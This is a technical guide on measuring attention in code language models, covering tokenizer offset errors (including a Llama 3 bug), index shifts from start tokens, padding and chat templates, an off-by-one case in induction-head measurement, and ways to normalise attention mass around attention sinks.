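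A script can convert a byte position `b` to a character position by decoding the bytes before it and counting the characters, with `len(data[:b].decode("utf-8"))`. Line endings can cause a similar shift. If the parser reads a Windows file as raw bytes while Python opens it as text for the tokenizer, Python by default replaces each two-character line ending with one character, so the gap between the two sets of positions grows by one with each line. The safest approach is to give the parser and the tokenizer the same string.

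The tokenizers library itself counts bytes at a lower level. A test in its source code, shown in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.23.1*, expects the range 0 to 12 for "Ġbelirtilen", which has eleven characters, because Ġ takes two bytes. Researchers who call such lower-level functions directly can't assume that the positions they get are counted in characters.

### Code that the model has written

A tokenizer converts a prompt from text to tokens, but a model generates code as tokens, and the library returns no offset mapping for them. One way to get a mapping is to decode the tokens into text and tokenize that text again, but this doesn't always restore the original tokens, as a user points out in the forum thread *Return_offsets_mapping when decoding*.

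A model can generate a text using different tokens from those the tokenizer normally produces for it. Suppose a model generates `.`, `factor` and `ial` as three tokens. The decoded text is `.factorial`, which Li and colleagues' tokenizer splits into two tokens. If the decoded text is tokenized again, every later token has an index one lower than in the attention matrix from the original run. The new offsets still match the text, so slicing the text with them doesn't reveal the error.

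The thread ends with a draft function that avoids tokenizing a second time. It decodes the generated tokens one by one, adds each result to the text so far, and records where each token starts and ends. Some characters, such as many emoji, take several tokens, none of which decodes to readable text alone. The function collects these tokens until they form a character and gives them all the same range. If any tokens remain unmatched, it stops with an error, which is much better than guessing. The draft still needs testing with the tokenizer in question. An earlier reply in the thread, written by a chatbot, recommends a tokenizer method that doesn't exist.

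Researchers can also run the model on the re-tokenized text and measure attention in this second run. The indices are then correct, but the measurements describe how the model processes the finished code, split into different tokens, rather than how it generated that code. Storing the original token ids makes both analyses possible.

The same problem arises when two programs build a prompt separately. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares the tokens that a training tool and a server produce for what should be the same prompt. The training tool produces a newline token that the server doesn't, so indices from one program would be wrong in the other from that point on. The article recommends decoding the tokens just before they enter the model and looking at the result.

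### The Llama 3 offset fault

All these methods rely on a correct offset mapping, and for a while a fault in the tokenizer software made Llama 3's wrong. Llama 3 is a general language model, but researchers also use it on code. In *Unexpected Results from Tokenizer*, the user justshao reported that the tokenizer returned the offsets (0,0), (0,0) and (6,6) for the text "Sample input". The first pair is correct because it belongs to the start token, which has no text. The other two should have been (0,6) and (6,12).

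The fault also affected Llama 3.1. In *tokenizer offset_mapping is incorrect*, Aflt98 tokenized "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", cut the text at the returned offsets, and got ten empty strings. The offsets for ` jumps` and ` over` were (19,19) and (25,25). For the target "jumps over", at 20 to 30, the overlap rule misses the first token and keeps the second, because 25 is inside the range. For a one-word target such as "fox", the rule selects no tokens.

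Some tokens still had correct offsets. In *BUGs on offset-mapping*, a user reports a longer text that begins with "Suppose", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into two tokens. Both had correct offsets, but the other fourteen tokens in the text had an empty range, so checking only the first word would not have revealed the error.

A byte-pair tokenizer, the type Llama 3 uses, normally builds tokens by merging smaller pieces step by step. In the source code on Docs.rs, a setting called `ignore_merges` makes the tokenizer first check whether the whole piece of text, usually a word with its space, is in the vocabulary. If it is, the tokenizer skips the merging and returns one token. The current code gives this token a range from 0 to its full length. The earlier code probably gave it a range of length zero, which would explain why only words that the tokenizer had to split got correct ranges.

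The developers fixed the fault in version 0.20.1 of tokenizers. The release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of tokenizers*, include the statement "the most awaited offset issue with Llama is fixed" and list a change to the offsets under `ignore_merges`. This version came out in 2024, before 5 November, the date that Code Maven, a catalogue of software packages, gives for version 0.20.3. The report about Llama 3 was still open after four months, according to a copy of the library's issue list on Ecosyste.ms. In the meantime, Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, wrote its own function to compute the offsets.

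New installations should rarely have the problem, since versions 0.22.2 and 0.23.3 together made up more than half of *tokenizers* downloads over the most recent quarter, according to pepy.tech. But reproducing an older study often means installing the package versions it used, which can bring the fault back. Saved offsets are simple to repair because the start positions were correct. In the reported examples, the correct end of each token is the start of the next one, and the last token ends where the text does. This repair works only if the offsets include the leading spaces.

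Llama 3 is one of several cases of wrong offsets. The release notes on NewReleases list earlier corrections, including one for characters that the tokenizer had split into several pieces. A later issue on Ecosyste.ms reports overlapping offsets for DeBERTa-v2 and XLM-RoBERTa, two encoders for ordinary text. A fixed version number therefore helps in repeating a study, but it doesn't show that the offsets are right.

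### Checks before measuring

The cheapest check is to print every selected token for a few dozen examples. The printed text should come from the ids that went into the model, not from the source, or it will hide the re-tokenization error. For the full dataset, assertions can do the same job:

```python
assert source[node_start:node_end] == intended
assert indices, "no token found"
start = offsets[indices[0]][0]
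end = offsets[indices[-1]][1]
assert source[start:end].strip() == intended
for i in indices:
    print(i, repr(tokenizer.decode([ids[i]])))
```

The first assertion catches positions in the wrong unit. In the `café` example, the slice is `f` and a space instead of `if`. The second catches searches that found nothing. The third catches the Llama 3 fault, even for "jumps over", where the rule returned a token. The call to `strip` allows for a leading space or a trailing newline. Tokens such as `.factor` also fail the third assertion, so the script should add these examples to the list of flagged cases instead of stopping.

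When a name is repeated, comparing strings cannot show that the script selected the wrong occurrence. To catch this error, the script must also print the line number and some surrounding code, and someone must check a sample of the output against the syntax tree. The best programs to sample are those in which the target string occurs more than once.

A failed search should produce a missing value, not zero. In Python, the sum of an empty list is 0, so a target that the script couldn't find looks like one that received no attention. Softmax gives every visible token a positive weight, so if a results table shows exactly 0.0 for a common word that the marker can see, the cause may be rounding of a small weight or a failed match, which is easy to test for.

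These false zeros can also create a difference between conditions. Suppose the true attention mass is 0.30 both in the original programs and in versions with renamed variables. If the search fails for 10% of the originals and 30% of the renamed versions, the averages are 0.27 and 0.21, and renaming appears to reduce attention by more than a fifth. Excluding the failures would restore both averages here, but it may not with real data, because the programs on which the search fails tend to have long names, dense punctuation or non-English text, and a model may treat such programs differently. Researchers should therefore report how many examples they dropped in each condition and why. When programs are paired, they should drop both versions if the search fails on either.

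## Index errors between the tokenizer and the attention matrix

Token indices that match the source code can still point to the wrong entries in the attention matrix. The model often receives a different sequence from the one the researcher indexed, with extra tokens in front or some tokens missing. As with a wrong token list, nothing warns the researcher of the error. In row 7 of the attention matrix for the `if`/`else` snippet, any of the eight visible entries would look plausible as the weight from `else` to `if`.

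The table shows where the weight from `else` to `if` ends up in some common cases.

| What the model receives | Row for `else` | Column for `if` |
|---|---|---|
| The snippet alone | 7 | 0 |
| A start token, then the snippet | 8 | 1 |
| Eight padding tokens, then the snippet | 15 | 8 |
| A chat template with 23 tokens before the snippet | 30 | 23 |
| The snippet, with its first five tokens already processed in an earlier run | 2 | 0 |

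### Start tokens

Many models expect a special token at the start of the input. Suppose a researcher tokenizes the code before `else`, counts seven tokens and concludes that `else` is at index 7. If the library adds a start token to the full prompt but not to this fragment, `else` is at index 8. The researcher would read `A[7, 0]` as the attention from `else` to `if`, but it is the weight from the newline to the start token. This weight may well be high, since start tokens are often attention sinks, and the researcher would then wrongly report strong attention from `else` to `if`.

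TransformerLens adds a start token by default, even for models trained without one. *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (TransformerLens, 2026) advises turning this setting off when tokenizing part of a prompt, because "off-by-one position errors usually trace back here".

The reverse mistake is to count a start token that the full prompt doesn't have at that point. If a researcher tokenizes an inserted comment separately to find its length, the tokenizer adds a start token to the comment. A five-token comment that starts at index 20 ends at index 24, but a count of six puts the end at 25, so the target also includes the first token after the comment.

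The TransformerLens function `get_token_position` finds a token's position in a prompt. If it receives text, it tokenizes the text and adds a start token if the current setting calls for one. If it receives token ids, the setting has no effect. Researchers should therefore pass it the ids that went into the model.

With Llama 2, the shift can depend on the text. *I blame the tokenizer*, a blog post about running many translation prompts that begin the same way, describes how the tokenizer puts a start token and a space before every fragment. The space merges with some words, such as "hello", but remains a separate token before others, so removing a fixed number of tokens from the front is correct for some fragments and wrong for others.

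The blog's author solved this by putting a globe emoji in front of each fragment. The emoji is a single token that never merges with the space, so the first two tokens are always the space and the emoji. The code checks this with two assertions, then removes both tokens. The same check makes sense for CodeLlama, the model in the studies of closing parentheses, because it is based on Llama 2.

### Padding

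When a model processes several prompts in a batch, all the sequences must have the same length, so the tokenizer adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. For decoders, the padding usually goes on the left so that every prompt ends in the last column. In an example from *TIL*, a tutorial on padding, a three-token prompt shares a batch with a seven-token one, and left padding moves the shorter prompt's start token from index 0 to index 4.

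If the 12-token snippet shares a batch with a 20-token prompt, padding shifts all its indices by eight. `A[7, 0]` is then the weight from one padding token to another. The longer prompt's indices don't change, so its measurements remain correct.

This can produce a false difference between conditions. Suppose the 20-token prompt is the same snippet with an eight-token comment at the top. The researcher tokenizes the two versions separately and finds `else` at position 7 without the comment and position 15 with it. In the batch, `else` is at position 15 in both. The measurement is therefore correct with the comment and wrong without it, so the comment appears to have changed the attention.

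With right padding, indices counted from the start stay correct, but the index -1, which selects the last position in Python, returns a padding token for every prompt shorter than the longest in the batch. The code in *I blame the tokenizer* avoids this by summing the attention mask, which has a 1 for each real token and a 0 for each padding token, and subtracting one to get the index of the last real token. With left padding, the same formula gives 11 for the snippet, which is the index of the newline after the first colon rather than of the last token.

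Counting padding tokens by their id isn't reliable either, because the start token can have the same id. If a tokenizer has no padding token, TransformerLens uses the end token for padding, and if it has no start token, TransformerLens uses the end token for that too. In the example with eight padding tokens, adding a start token to both prompts would then bring the count to nine.

Padding can also change the attention itself. In the Hugging Face forum post *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi describes adding four padding tokens before "Hello, my dog is cute" and masking them correctly. GPT-2's continuation changed from a sentence about a puppy to the word "hello" repeated ten times. According to a reply, the code had not adjusted the position ids, which specify each token's place in the sequence. Every word's position was therefore four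 too high. In such a case, the attention values would still be wrong after correcting the row and column indices.

### Chat templates and truncation

A model trained for conversation usually receives its input in a chat template, which adds markers for the speakers' turns and sometimes a system prompt the user didn't write. If the template puts 23 tokens before the code, the index of every code token rises by 23. This shift is especially misleading when researchers compare a base model with its chat version, because only the chat version uses a template. Adding a constant to the old indices doesn't always correct the error, because some templates also remove whitespace from the start of a message, which can delete indentation at the start of a Python fragment. Another common mistake is to apply a template that includes a start token and then let the tokenizer add a second one.

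The best approach is to build the complete prompt first, and then find the code in it and compute the offsets from that text.

By default, TransformerLens truncates text that exceeds the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process. Suppose a program has 2,300 tokens and the window holds 2,048. If the tokenizer cuts from the right, the last 252 tokens disappear. Looking up a marker at index 2,299 then causes an error, which at least reveals the problem, but index -1 silently selects a token from the middle of the program. If the tokenizer cuts from the left, the end of the program remains and the index of every remaining token falls by 252. Comparing the number of tokens before and after truncation catches both cases.

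### Rows, columns, layers and heads

An ordinary run of a model in Transformers, Hugging Face's model library, returns one attention tensor per layer. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, its axes are batch, head, sequence and sequence. The last two have the same length, so the shape doesn't show which is for queries and which is for keys. The mask diagram in Hugging Face's *Attention backends* has queries as rows and keys as columns, the same order as in TransformerLens.

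Swapping the layer and head indices is harder to notice than swapping rows and columns, which produces suspicious zeros in a decoder. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a script that swaps the two indices returns head 5 in layer 1 instead of head 1 in layer 5, and no combination raises an error. In a model with 32 layers and 40 heads per layer, the swap raises an error only for head numbers of 32 or more.

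### Attention during generation

In Transformers, the text-generation function `generate` returns attention in a different form from an ordinary forward pass. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes a tuple with one element per generated token, each containing one tensor per layer. After `generate`, `attentions[5]` therefore holds the attention from all layers at step 5, rather than the attention from layer 5 for the whole sequence.

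The shapes differ as well. At the first step, the model processes the whole prompt. After that, it normally reuses the stored keys and values of earlier tokens and only computes a query for the newest one. For a 12-token prompt and five generated tokens, each head returns these matrices:

| Step | Token that the step generates | Queries in the matrix | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 0 to 11 | 12 × 12 |
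| 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 × 13 |
| 2 | 14 | 13 | 1 × 14 |
| 3 | 15 | 14 | 1 × 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 1 × 16 |

The row of token 12 is in step 1, even though step 0 generated the token. For a prompt of `P` tokens, the row of a generated token at position `t` is:

```python
row = attentions[t - P + 1][layer][0, head, 0]
```

Without the `+ 1`, the code returns the row from which the model predicted the token, which is the next-token shift again. For the first generated token (`t = 12`), the code instead goes to step 0 and returns the row of the first prompt token, which can only attend to itself. The last generated token has no row, because the model never uses it as a query.

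Beam search can also cause index errors. It extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, a batch entry can continue the text from a different entry, so the first entry at step 3 may belong to a different text than the first entry at step 4. Hugging Face returns `beam_indices` for tracing which entries belong to the final text.

It's usually easier to store the generated ids and rerun the model on the complete sequence, which gives a square matrix for every layer. Splitting a prompt in two to reuse the first part also produces a rectangular matrix for the second part. With 20 stored tokens and five new ones, each head returns five rows and 25 columns, and position 22 is in row 2. TransformerLens' source code includes a warning against adding a start token to the second part, since this would shift every position after the join.

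### Fast attention and missing weights

Fast implementations avoid storing the full attention matrix, which takes a lot of memory for long inputs. Transformers defaults to PyTorch's scaled dot product attention (SDPA). The SDPA function, *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, returns only the attention output, so Transformers has no weights to pass on. FlashAttention, another common choice, processes the matrix in small blocks and doesn't store it either.

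Recent versions of Transformers issue a warning and return `None` when attention weights are requested under SDPA. Loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the basic implementation, which returns the weights. Researchers working with gpt-oss have to choose the implementation deliberately. Hugging Face's *gpt oss* recommends Flash Attention or Flex Attention because the model's attention sinks don't work with SDPA.

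When code treats a model's output as a tuple, Transformers leaves out every attribute that is `None`. If the attention weights are missing, a script that reads the last element for them may get the hidden states (the vectors at each position) instead. Indexing into the hidden states can return a wrong value without raising an error. Accessing `outputs.attentions` by name avoids this.

An older version of the library had a less obvious fault. In the forum thread *Why are Llama2 attention weights not lower triangular?*, a user gave Llama 2 the text "Cats chase dogs" and printed the attention weights from the first head of the first layer. Each of the matrix's six rows added up to one, but the first token, which should attend only to itself, had a weight of 0.35 on itself and 0.26 on the last token. A reply explained that the library used SDPA by default and did not return the causal mask, so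 the weights included later tokens.

Without the mask, even the entries for visible tokens were too small. In the second row, the two visible weights were 0.3714 and 0.3745. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.498 and 0.502, which are the correct weights for this head if its scores were right. This repair isn't safe in later layers, because the queries and keys there would also be wrong if the model itself ran without the mask.

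A custom mask can cause a similar problem. The basic implementation adds the mask to the attention scores, so the mask must contain 0 for visible tokens and minus infinity for hidden ones. Hugging Face describes the common mistake of using floating-point 1 for visible tokens and 0 for hidden ones instead. This raises the scores of visible tokens by 1 but doesn't exclude any token.

### An off-by-one error in measuring induction heads

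In 2026, a developer described an index error that neither a test suite nor a comparison with the literature had revealed. The project was a small reproduction of published results on GPT-2 small, which is not a code model, and it measured induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. If the input contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, an induction head attends from the second A to the earlier B and makes another B more likely.

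Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define these heads by their behaviour on a random sequence that repeats. Random tokens are useful here because the model can't guess the next one from its knowledge of language. For a sequence of four tokens, the input looks like this:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
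| Token | A | B | C | D | A | B | C | D |

An induction head should attend from the second B, at position 5, to the first C, at position 2. The target for a marker at position $q$ is therefore at position $q-N+1$, where $N$ is the length of the sequence. A head's score is its average attention weight on this target.

The project's first release used $q-N$ instead. For the second B, that is the position of the first B, so the code measured attention to the earlier copy of the same token. Heads that attend to this position are called duplicate-token heads, and they have a different function from induction heads. Yet in that release the project reported finding all five induction heads known from earlier work.

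The tests passed because the developer had based them on the same wrong formula. The array shapes didn't reveal the error either, because with $N=32$ both the wrong code and the corrected code use 31 markers and 31 targets.

The developer noticed the error about two hours after the release, while writing an explanation of the formula for the next release. A worked example in the explanation placed the marker at $N+1$, described the head as having just seen the first token of the sequence, and gave position 1 as the target. The code also gave position 1, but that position holds the second token. The developer didn't know whether the head was supposed to attend to the earlier copy or to the token after it, and went back to the paper to check.

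The old formula would have been correct if $q$ had meant the position of the token the model is about to predict, because the row would then have been $q-1$. This may be why it seemed right, since it combined the row of one token with the target for another.

The corrected code ran on ten random sequences and put the five known heads in the first five places:

| Head | Score |
|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 5 | 0.927 |
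| Layer 7, head 10 | 0.897 |
| Layer 6, head 9 | 0.887 |
| Layer 5, head 1 | 0.856 |
| Layer 7, head 2 | 0.810 |
| Layer 10, head 7 (not on the published list) | 0.545 |

Low scores under the old formula should have been an early warning of the error, since an induction head should score close to one on this input. A head that gives 0.927 of its attention to the correct target has little left for any other. With the old formula, the best head can have scored at most about 0.11, and the fifth at most about 0.22. The developer's account doesn't include the old scores or explain how all five heads still made the list.

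The second release also switched off the five heads, which raised the model's loss on the repeated tokens from 0.71 to 5.31. This is good evidence that the heads matter for predicting those tokens, but the test couldn't have revealed the index error, because the developer took the five heads from the published list and would have gotten the same result with the old formula.

### Testing the indices

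Researchers can test the function that looks up a weight on an invented matrix before they use a model. Each entry should encode its own row and column:

```python
fake = torch.arange(20)[:, None] * 100 + torch.arange(20)
assert read_weight(fake, marker=7, target=0) == 700
```

If the function returns 7, it has swapped the axes. If it returns 801, it has added a start-token correction to indices that didn't need one. A larger number can also encode the layer and head in separate digits.

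This test doesn't show whether the model's row 7 belongs to `else`. In a decoder, researchers can check this by replacing the marker with another single token and comparing the attention matrices. A change at one position can't affect earlier rows, so apart from rounding differences, the first row that changes is at the marker's true index. The same method finds the target's index. A token at position 0 is an exception, because row 0 always contains a single weight of 1, so the change doesn't appear until row 1. The replacement must not change how the tokenizer splits the neighbouring text.

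The repeated random sequence tests the whole measurement on a real model:

```python
q = torch.arange(N, 2 * N - 1)
scores = A[:, q, q - N + 1].mean(dim=1)
```

Here `A` contains all heads of one layer, and the input has no start token. For GPT-2 small, the scores should be close to those in the table. Other models have different induction heads, so the list doesn't apply to a code model. But Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form in language models of every size they studied with more than one layer, so if no head in a code model scores highly, an index error is a likely cause. This test checks only the distance between marker and target. If a start token moves both by one, the distance stays the same and the scores hardly change, so the test that changes a token is still needed.

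When researchers find an index error, they should add a test that fails if the error recurs. The developer's second release includes such a test for the old formula. It creates a matrix with all the attention on $q-N$ and checks that the induction score is zero. Unlike the original tests, it takes its expected value from the definition in the paper rather than from the code.

To check the indices for batches, researchers can run a few prompts alone and then in a batch with longer ones. If a prompt gets eight padding tokens on the left, `batch[i + 8, j + 8]` should match `single[i, j]` except for small rounding differences. If the matrices match only at a different shift, the indices are wrong. If they don't match at any shift, the cause may be the mask or the position ids, as in wangkuiyi's example.

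Each row of the attention matrix should also add up to one, except in gpt-oss, and a decoder's weights on later tokens should all be zero. Both checks are necessary. The Llama 2 matrix passed the first but failed the second. Neither check would detect swapped layers and heads.

Researchers should repeat the main measurement with the marker and the target each moved by -1 and +1, separately and together. Moving both simulates a missing start token, while moving only one simulates a wrong formula. If a shifted version gives a much stronger result, they should recheck the indices before reporting. In the induction-head project, moving the target by +1 would have raised the best head's score from at most 0.11 to about 0.93.

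When the target is at position 0, shifting it by -1 gives the index -1, which Python interprets as the last column. For `else` in the snippet, the mask sets that column to zero, so the attention would seem to disappear as soon as the index moves. The researcher could take this as proof that the original position was correct. The script should leave out any shift that goes past the start of the sequence.

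A strong result at a neighbouring position can occur even when the index is correct. Some heads attend to the token after the one a researcher would expect, as induction heads do, and others spread their attention over several neighbouring tokens. The test with a changed token can distinguish these cases from an index error because it doesn't depend on where the head attends.

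## How attention mass is computed and normalised

Even when the token indices are correct, there are far more attention weights than researchers can report. For a two-token marker and a five-token target, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 10,240 weights per program. Researchers can reduce these to one number in several reasonable ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions.

### The formula

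In a single head, the attention mass is the sum of the weights from a marker token to all the target's tokens. If the marker has several tokens, researchers average their sums. Many then average over heads, layers and examples as well:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E}\;\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h}\;\frac{1}{|M_e|}\sum_{i \in M_e}\;\sum_{j \in T_e} a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$$

Here $E$ is the set of examples, $L$ is the number of layers and $H$ is the number of heads per layer. $M_e$ and $T_e$ are the token indices of the marker and the target in example $e$, and $a^{(l,h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight from token $i$ to token $j$ in head $h$ of layer $l$.

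The formula sums over keys because the weights in a row are shares of a single total. A marker that gives 0.10 to `.factor` and 0.08 to `ial` gives 0.18 to the two together. Averaging them would produce 0.09, so a name would seem to receive less attention just because the tokenizer had split it. The formula does not sum over queries, because each marker token has its own row of weights that adds up to one. Summing over a three-token marker could produce a mass of up to 3, and longer markers would seem to attend more to everything.

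For a tensor `A` with the heads, queries and keys of one layer, this line returns one value per head:

```python
mass = A[:, marker][:, :, target].sum(-1).mean(-1)
```

### Comparing the measures

Suppose a marker can attend to ten tokens. Its attention weights are 0.50 on the first token and 0.08 and 0.04 on the two target tokens. The remaining 0.38 is split equally among the other seven tokens, at about 0.054 each.

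Researchers can judge whether the attention mass of 0.12 is large by comparing it with the target's key share, the fraction of visible tokens that belong to the target. The key share equals the mass the target would get if the marker attended equally to all visible tokens. Here it is 2/10, or 0.20. Dividing the mass by the key share gives a ratio of 0.6, so the marker attends to the target less than it would under uniform attention.

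| Measure | Value here | Effect of a longer target | Effect of a longer input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total mass | 0.12 | rises | tends to fall |
| Mass per target token | 0.06 | none if attention is even | tends to fall |
| Mass divided by key share | 0.6 | none if attention is even | none if attention is even |
| Share of the target's weights above 0.3 | 0 | tends to fall | tends to fall |
| Largest weight on the target | 0.08 | tends to rise | tends to fall |
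| Entropy of the row | 1.78 | none | tends to rise |

Dividing attention mass by the target's share of the keys corrects for target and input length only if attention is roughly even. A head that always gives 0.3 to one token has a ratio of 3 in a ten-token input and 300 in a thousand-token input, although its behaviour is the same. Mass per target token can also change when the head's behaviour does not. If a head attends to a single variable in a condition, adding ten irrelevant tokens to that condition lowers the average.

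With a threshold of 0.3, at most three tokens in a row of attention weights can count, because four weights above 0.3 would add up to more than one. In a 30-token target, at most 10% of the weights from one marker can therefore pass the threshold.

Entropy, defined as $-\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$, measures how widely a row spreads its attention. An entropy of 1.78 is close to that of a row divided equally among six tokens, and the maximum for ten tokens is 2.30. Entropy does not depend on which tokens receive the attention, so a head that attends only to the target can have the same entropy as one that attends only to a comma.

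### What the averages hide

Averaging attention mass across a layer's heads can hide a head that specialises in the target. If one of 32 heads assigns 0.90 of its attention to the target and the others assign 0.01 each, the average is 0.038, the same as if every head assigned 0.038. Researchers should therefore publish the values for individual heads along with the average.

Some researchers use only the last layer instead of averaging over layers, and this is the default setting in *TokenScope*. *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation* (2024), a paper about making models attend more to the user's prompt, also does this, citing Wan and colleagues' finding that deeper layers capture more of a program's structure. But that finding comes from encoders, while most models that generate code are decoders. In a decoder, the last layer's attention at a position can affect only the prediction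 made there, because no later layer can pass the result to other tokens. Any information gathered at `else` for later tokens to use must therefore arrive there in an earlier layer.

Averaging over examples is mainly a problem for ratios. Suppose a target receives a mass of 0.20 in two programs, but makes up 50% of the visible tokens in one and 2% in the other. The ratios of mass to token share are 0.4 and 10, which average 5.2, or about five times as much attention as expected. Dividing the average mass by the average share of visible tokens instead gives 0.77, which is less than expected. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives 2, but here it's more informative to report that the two programs have very different ratios.

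### Attention sinks

In the ten-token example, half of the attention goes to the first token. This is quite modest for a large language model. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\text{sink rate} = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l,h} \mathbf{1}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} a^{(l,h)}_{i0} > \epsilon\right)$$

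The inner sum runs over all $n$ queries, and position 0 is the first token. With a threshold of 0.8, the rate was 46% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73% for 70B and 78% for 405B. These are general models rather than code models.

A low threshold makes this measure misleading for short snippets. Early rows in a decoder's attention matrix cover only a few tokens, so the first token gets a large share of the weight even when attention is spread evenly. With ten tokens and even attention, the average weight on the first token is 0.29, just below the threshold of 0.3 that Barbero and colleagues use elsewhere. With 100 tokens, it is 0.05.

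Sinks are usually explained by the softmax, which makes every head's attention weights sum to one even if no token is relevant. The sink receives the attention that isn't needed elsewhere. Barbero and colleagues give an example from Gemma 7B, where a head in the first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it was an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token. The start token's value vector is the smallest in the example, so attending to it adds very little to the marker's vector and the head is effectively switched off. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* makes a similar argument mathematically for tasks in which a trigger switches a behaviour on.

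Barbero and colleagues also argue that sinks protect the model as a whole from too much mixing. Attention mixes information from different tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much more if they had removed the start token. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text with different context lengths. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts developed more. This fits the argument, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since a longer input may also give a head more occasions to do nothing.

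Studies have found different mechanisms behind the sink. In Llama-2-7B, according to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), the weight on the first token is low in the initial layers and jumps around layer 2, where the length of that token's vector also jumps. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces GPT-2's sink to a learned bias in the queries, the way the first layer transforms the position information, and the structure of the matrix that produces the keys. In tests that included code, disrupting any of these three components weakened, removed or moved the sink. But other models have sinks without one or another of them, so the explanation doesn't apply to every architecture. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes designs that add gates or clip the attention to reduce sinks. Researchers therefore have to measure the sink in each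 model they study.

An attention sink isn't always at the first token. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) show a head in Phi-3 Medium with two sinks, the second of which receives attention from the tokens after it. They argue that such later sinks mark a group of tokens as belonging together, so that deeper layers can treat the group as a unit. If so, attention to a later sink may carry information about the input's structure, and discarding it as noise would be a mistake.

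### Taking the sink out of the measurement

Researchers can remove the sink by dropping its weight and dividing each remaining weight by their sum. In the ten-token example, that sum is 0.50, so the target's mass becomes 0.12/0.50 = 0.24. The target makes up two of the nine remaining tokens, a key share of 0.222. The ratio of mass to key share therefore rises from 0.6 to 1.08, and the marker now seems to attend to the target slightly more than it would under uniform attention.

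This calculation has an exact meaning. Because the softmax preserves the ratio between any two weights in a row, 0.24 is the mass that this head would have given to the target if a mask had hidden the first token from the marker. For a sink with weight $s$ among $n$ visible tokens, the new ratio is

$$\text{new ratio} = \text{old ratio} \times \frac{n-1}{n(1-s)}$$

The factor is 1.8 in the example and almost 5 with a sink of 0.8 and a long input. It is the same for every target in the row, so removing the sink never changes which of two targets receives more attention from a given marker. Removing the sink does change comparisons with a fixed standard, such as the key share or a threshold, and comparisons between rows whose sinks differ in size.

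Both versions are legitimate. The first measures how much of the head's attention goes to the target, and the second measures how the head divides the attention left after the sink. The second can be very misleading when little attention remains. A head that gives 0.99 to the sink and 0.006 to the target has a sink-free mass of 0.6, although it contributes almost nothing. Researchers should report the sink's weight next to the corrected mass, and set in advance the minimum remainder a row needs to be included.

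A ratio of 1.08 is uninteresting even when the remainder is large. Without the first token, the row's entropy is 2.18, close to the 2.20 that nine equal weights would give, so this head attends almost equally to everything except the sink.

Deleting the start token from the input is not a substitute for dropping its weight. Barbero and colleagues trained some of their small models with a start token always in first place. Leaving it out afterwards reduced the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% but raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, so the attention weights came from a model that no longer worked properly. Models trained without a start token formed the sink on whatever token came first, which in the `if`/`else` snippet is the target. Researchers can separate the sink from the target by putting the same unrelated line above the code in every condition.

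Researchers also need to decide whether a target line includes its newline. *Anchor Attention, Small Cache* (2024) examined four decoders on common programming benchmarks and found that, with the sink tokens excluded, 78.2% of CodeLlama-7B's attention went to newlines. The paper suggests that the model compresses each line into the newline at its end. If so, a whole-line target should include the newline, because the line's content can be read there. But a newline may also attract attention for reasons unrelated to the line. Since including it could multiply the target's mass, researchers should report the result with and without it.

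### The threshold of 0.3 and its critics

Most early studies of attention in code models used encoders. In the best known, Wan and colleagues ran CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model trained with data-flow information, on 5,000 code snippets. For each head, they calculated what share of the attention weights above 0.3 connected tokens with the same parent in the syntax tree. They excluded attention to the special tokens at the start and between segments, as well as heads with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3. The best head in CodeBERT reached 67.25% and the best in GraphCodeBERT 59%, and both were in the last two layers.

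To separate heads that react to the content of tokens from those that react to position, they also calculated a variability score:

$$\text{variability} = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} \left|a_{ij}(c) - \bar{a}_{ij}\right|}{2\sum_{c}\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}(c)}$$

Here $a_{ij}(c)$ is the weight in snippet $c$ and $\bar{a}_{ij}$ is the average weight between the same two positions over all snippets. A head that always attends to the next token scores 0. If a head puts all its attention on one position in half the snippets and on another in the other half, it scores 0.5. The best-aligned CodeBERT head had a high score, so it wasn't simply attending to a fixed position. But a head that attends to the nearest comma would also vary between snippets, so the score can't show that a head follows the syntax. The score also covers only the first ten tokens of each snippet, which in a function are mostly its name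 and parameters.

*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) challenges the reliance on high weights. It found that weights above 0.3 capture only a small proportion of a program's syntactic relations. Wan and colleagues calculated precision, the share of high weights that match a relation, rather than recall, the share of relations that have a high weight.

Suppose a program has 100 relations and a head has ten weights above 0.3, seven of them on relations. The precision is 70% and the recall is 7%. If a lower threshold includes 80 weights, 40 of them on relations, precision falls to 50% and recall rises to 40%. The F-score, which combines the two, rises from 0.13 to 0.44. The *Critical Study* compared thresholds this way on real heads and found that the F-score was highest at 0.05 for most heads in all its models. It used this threshold in all its experiments, including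 those on data flow, which connects variables to the places where their values come from.

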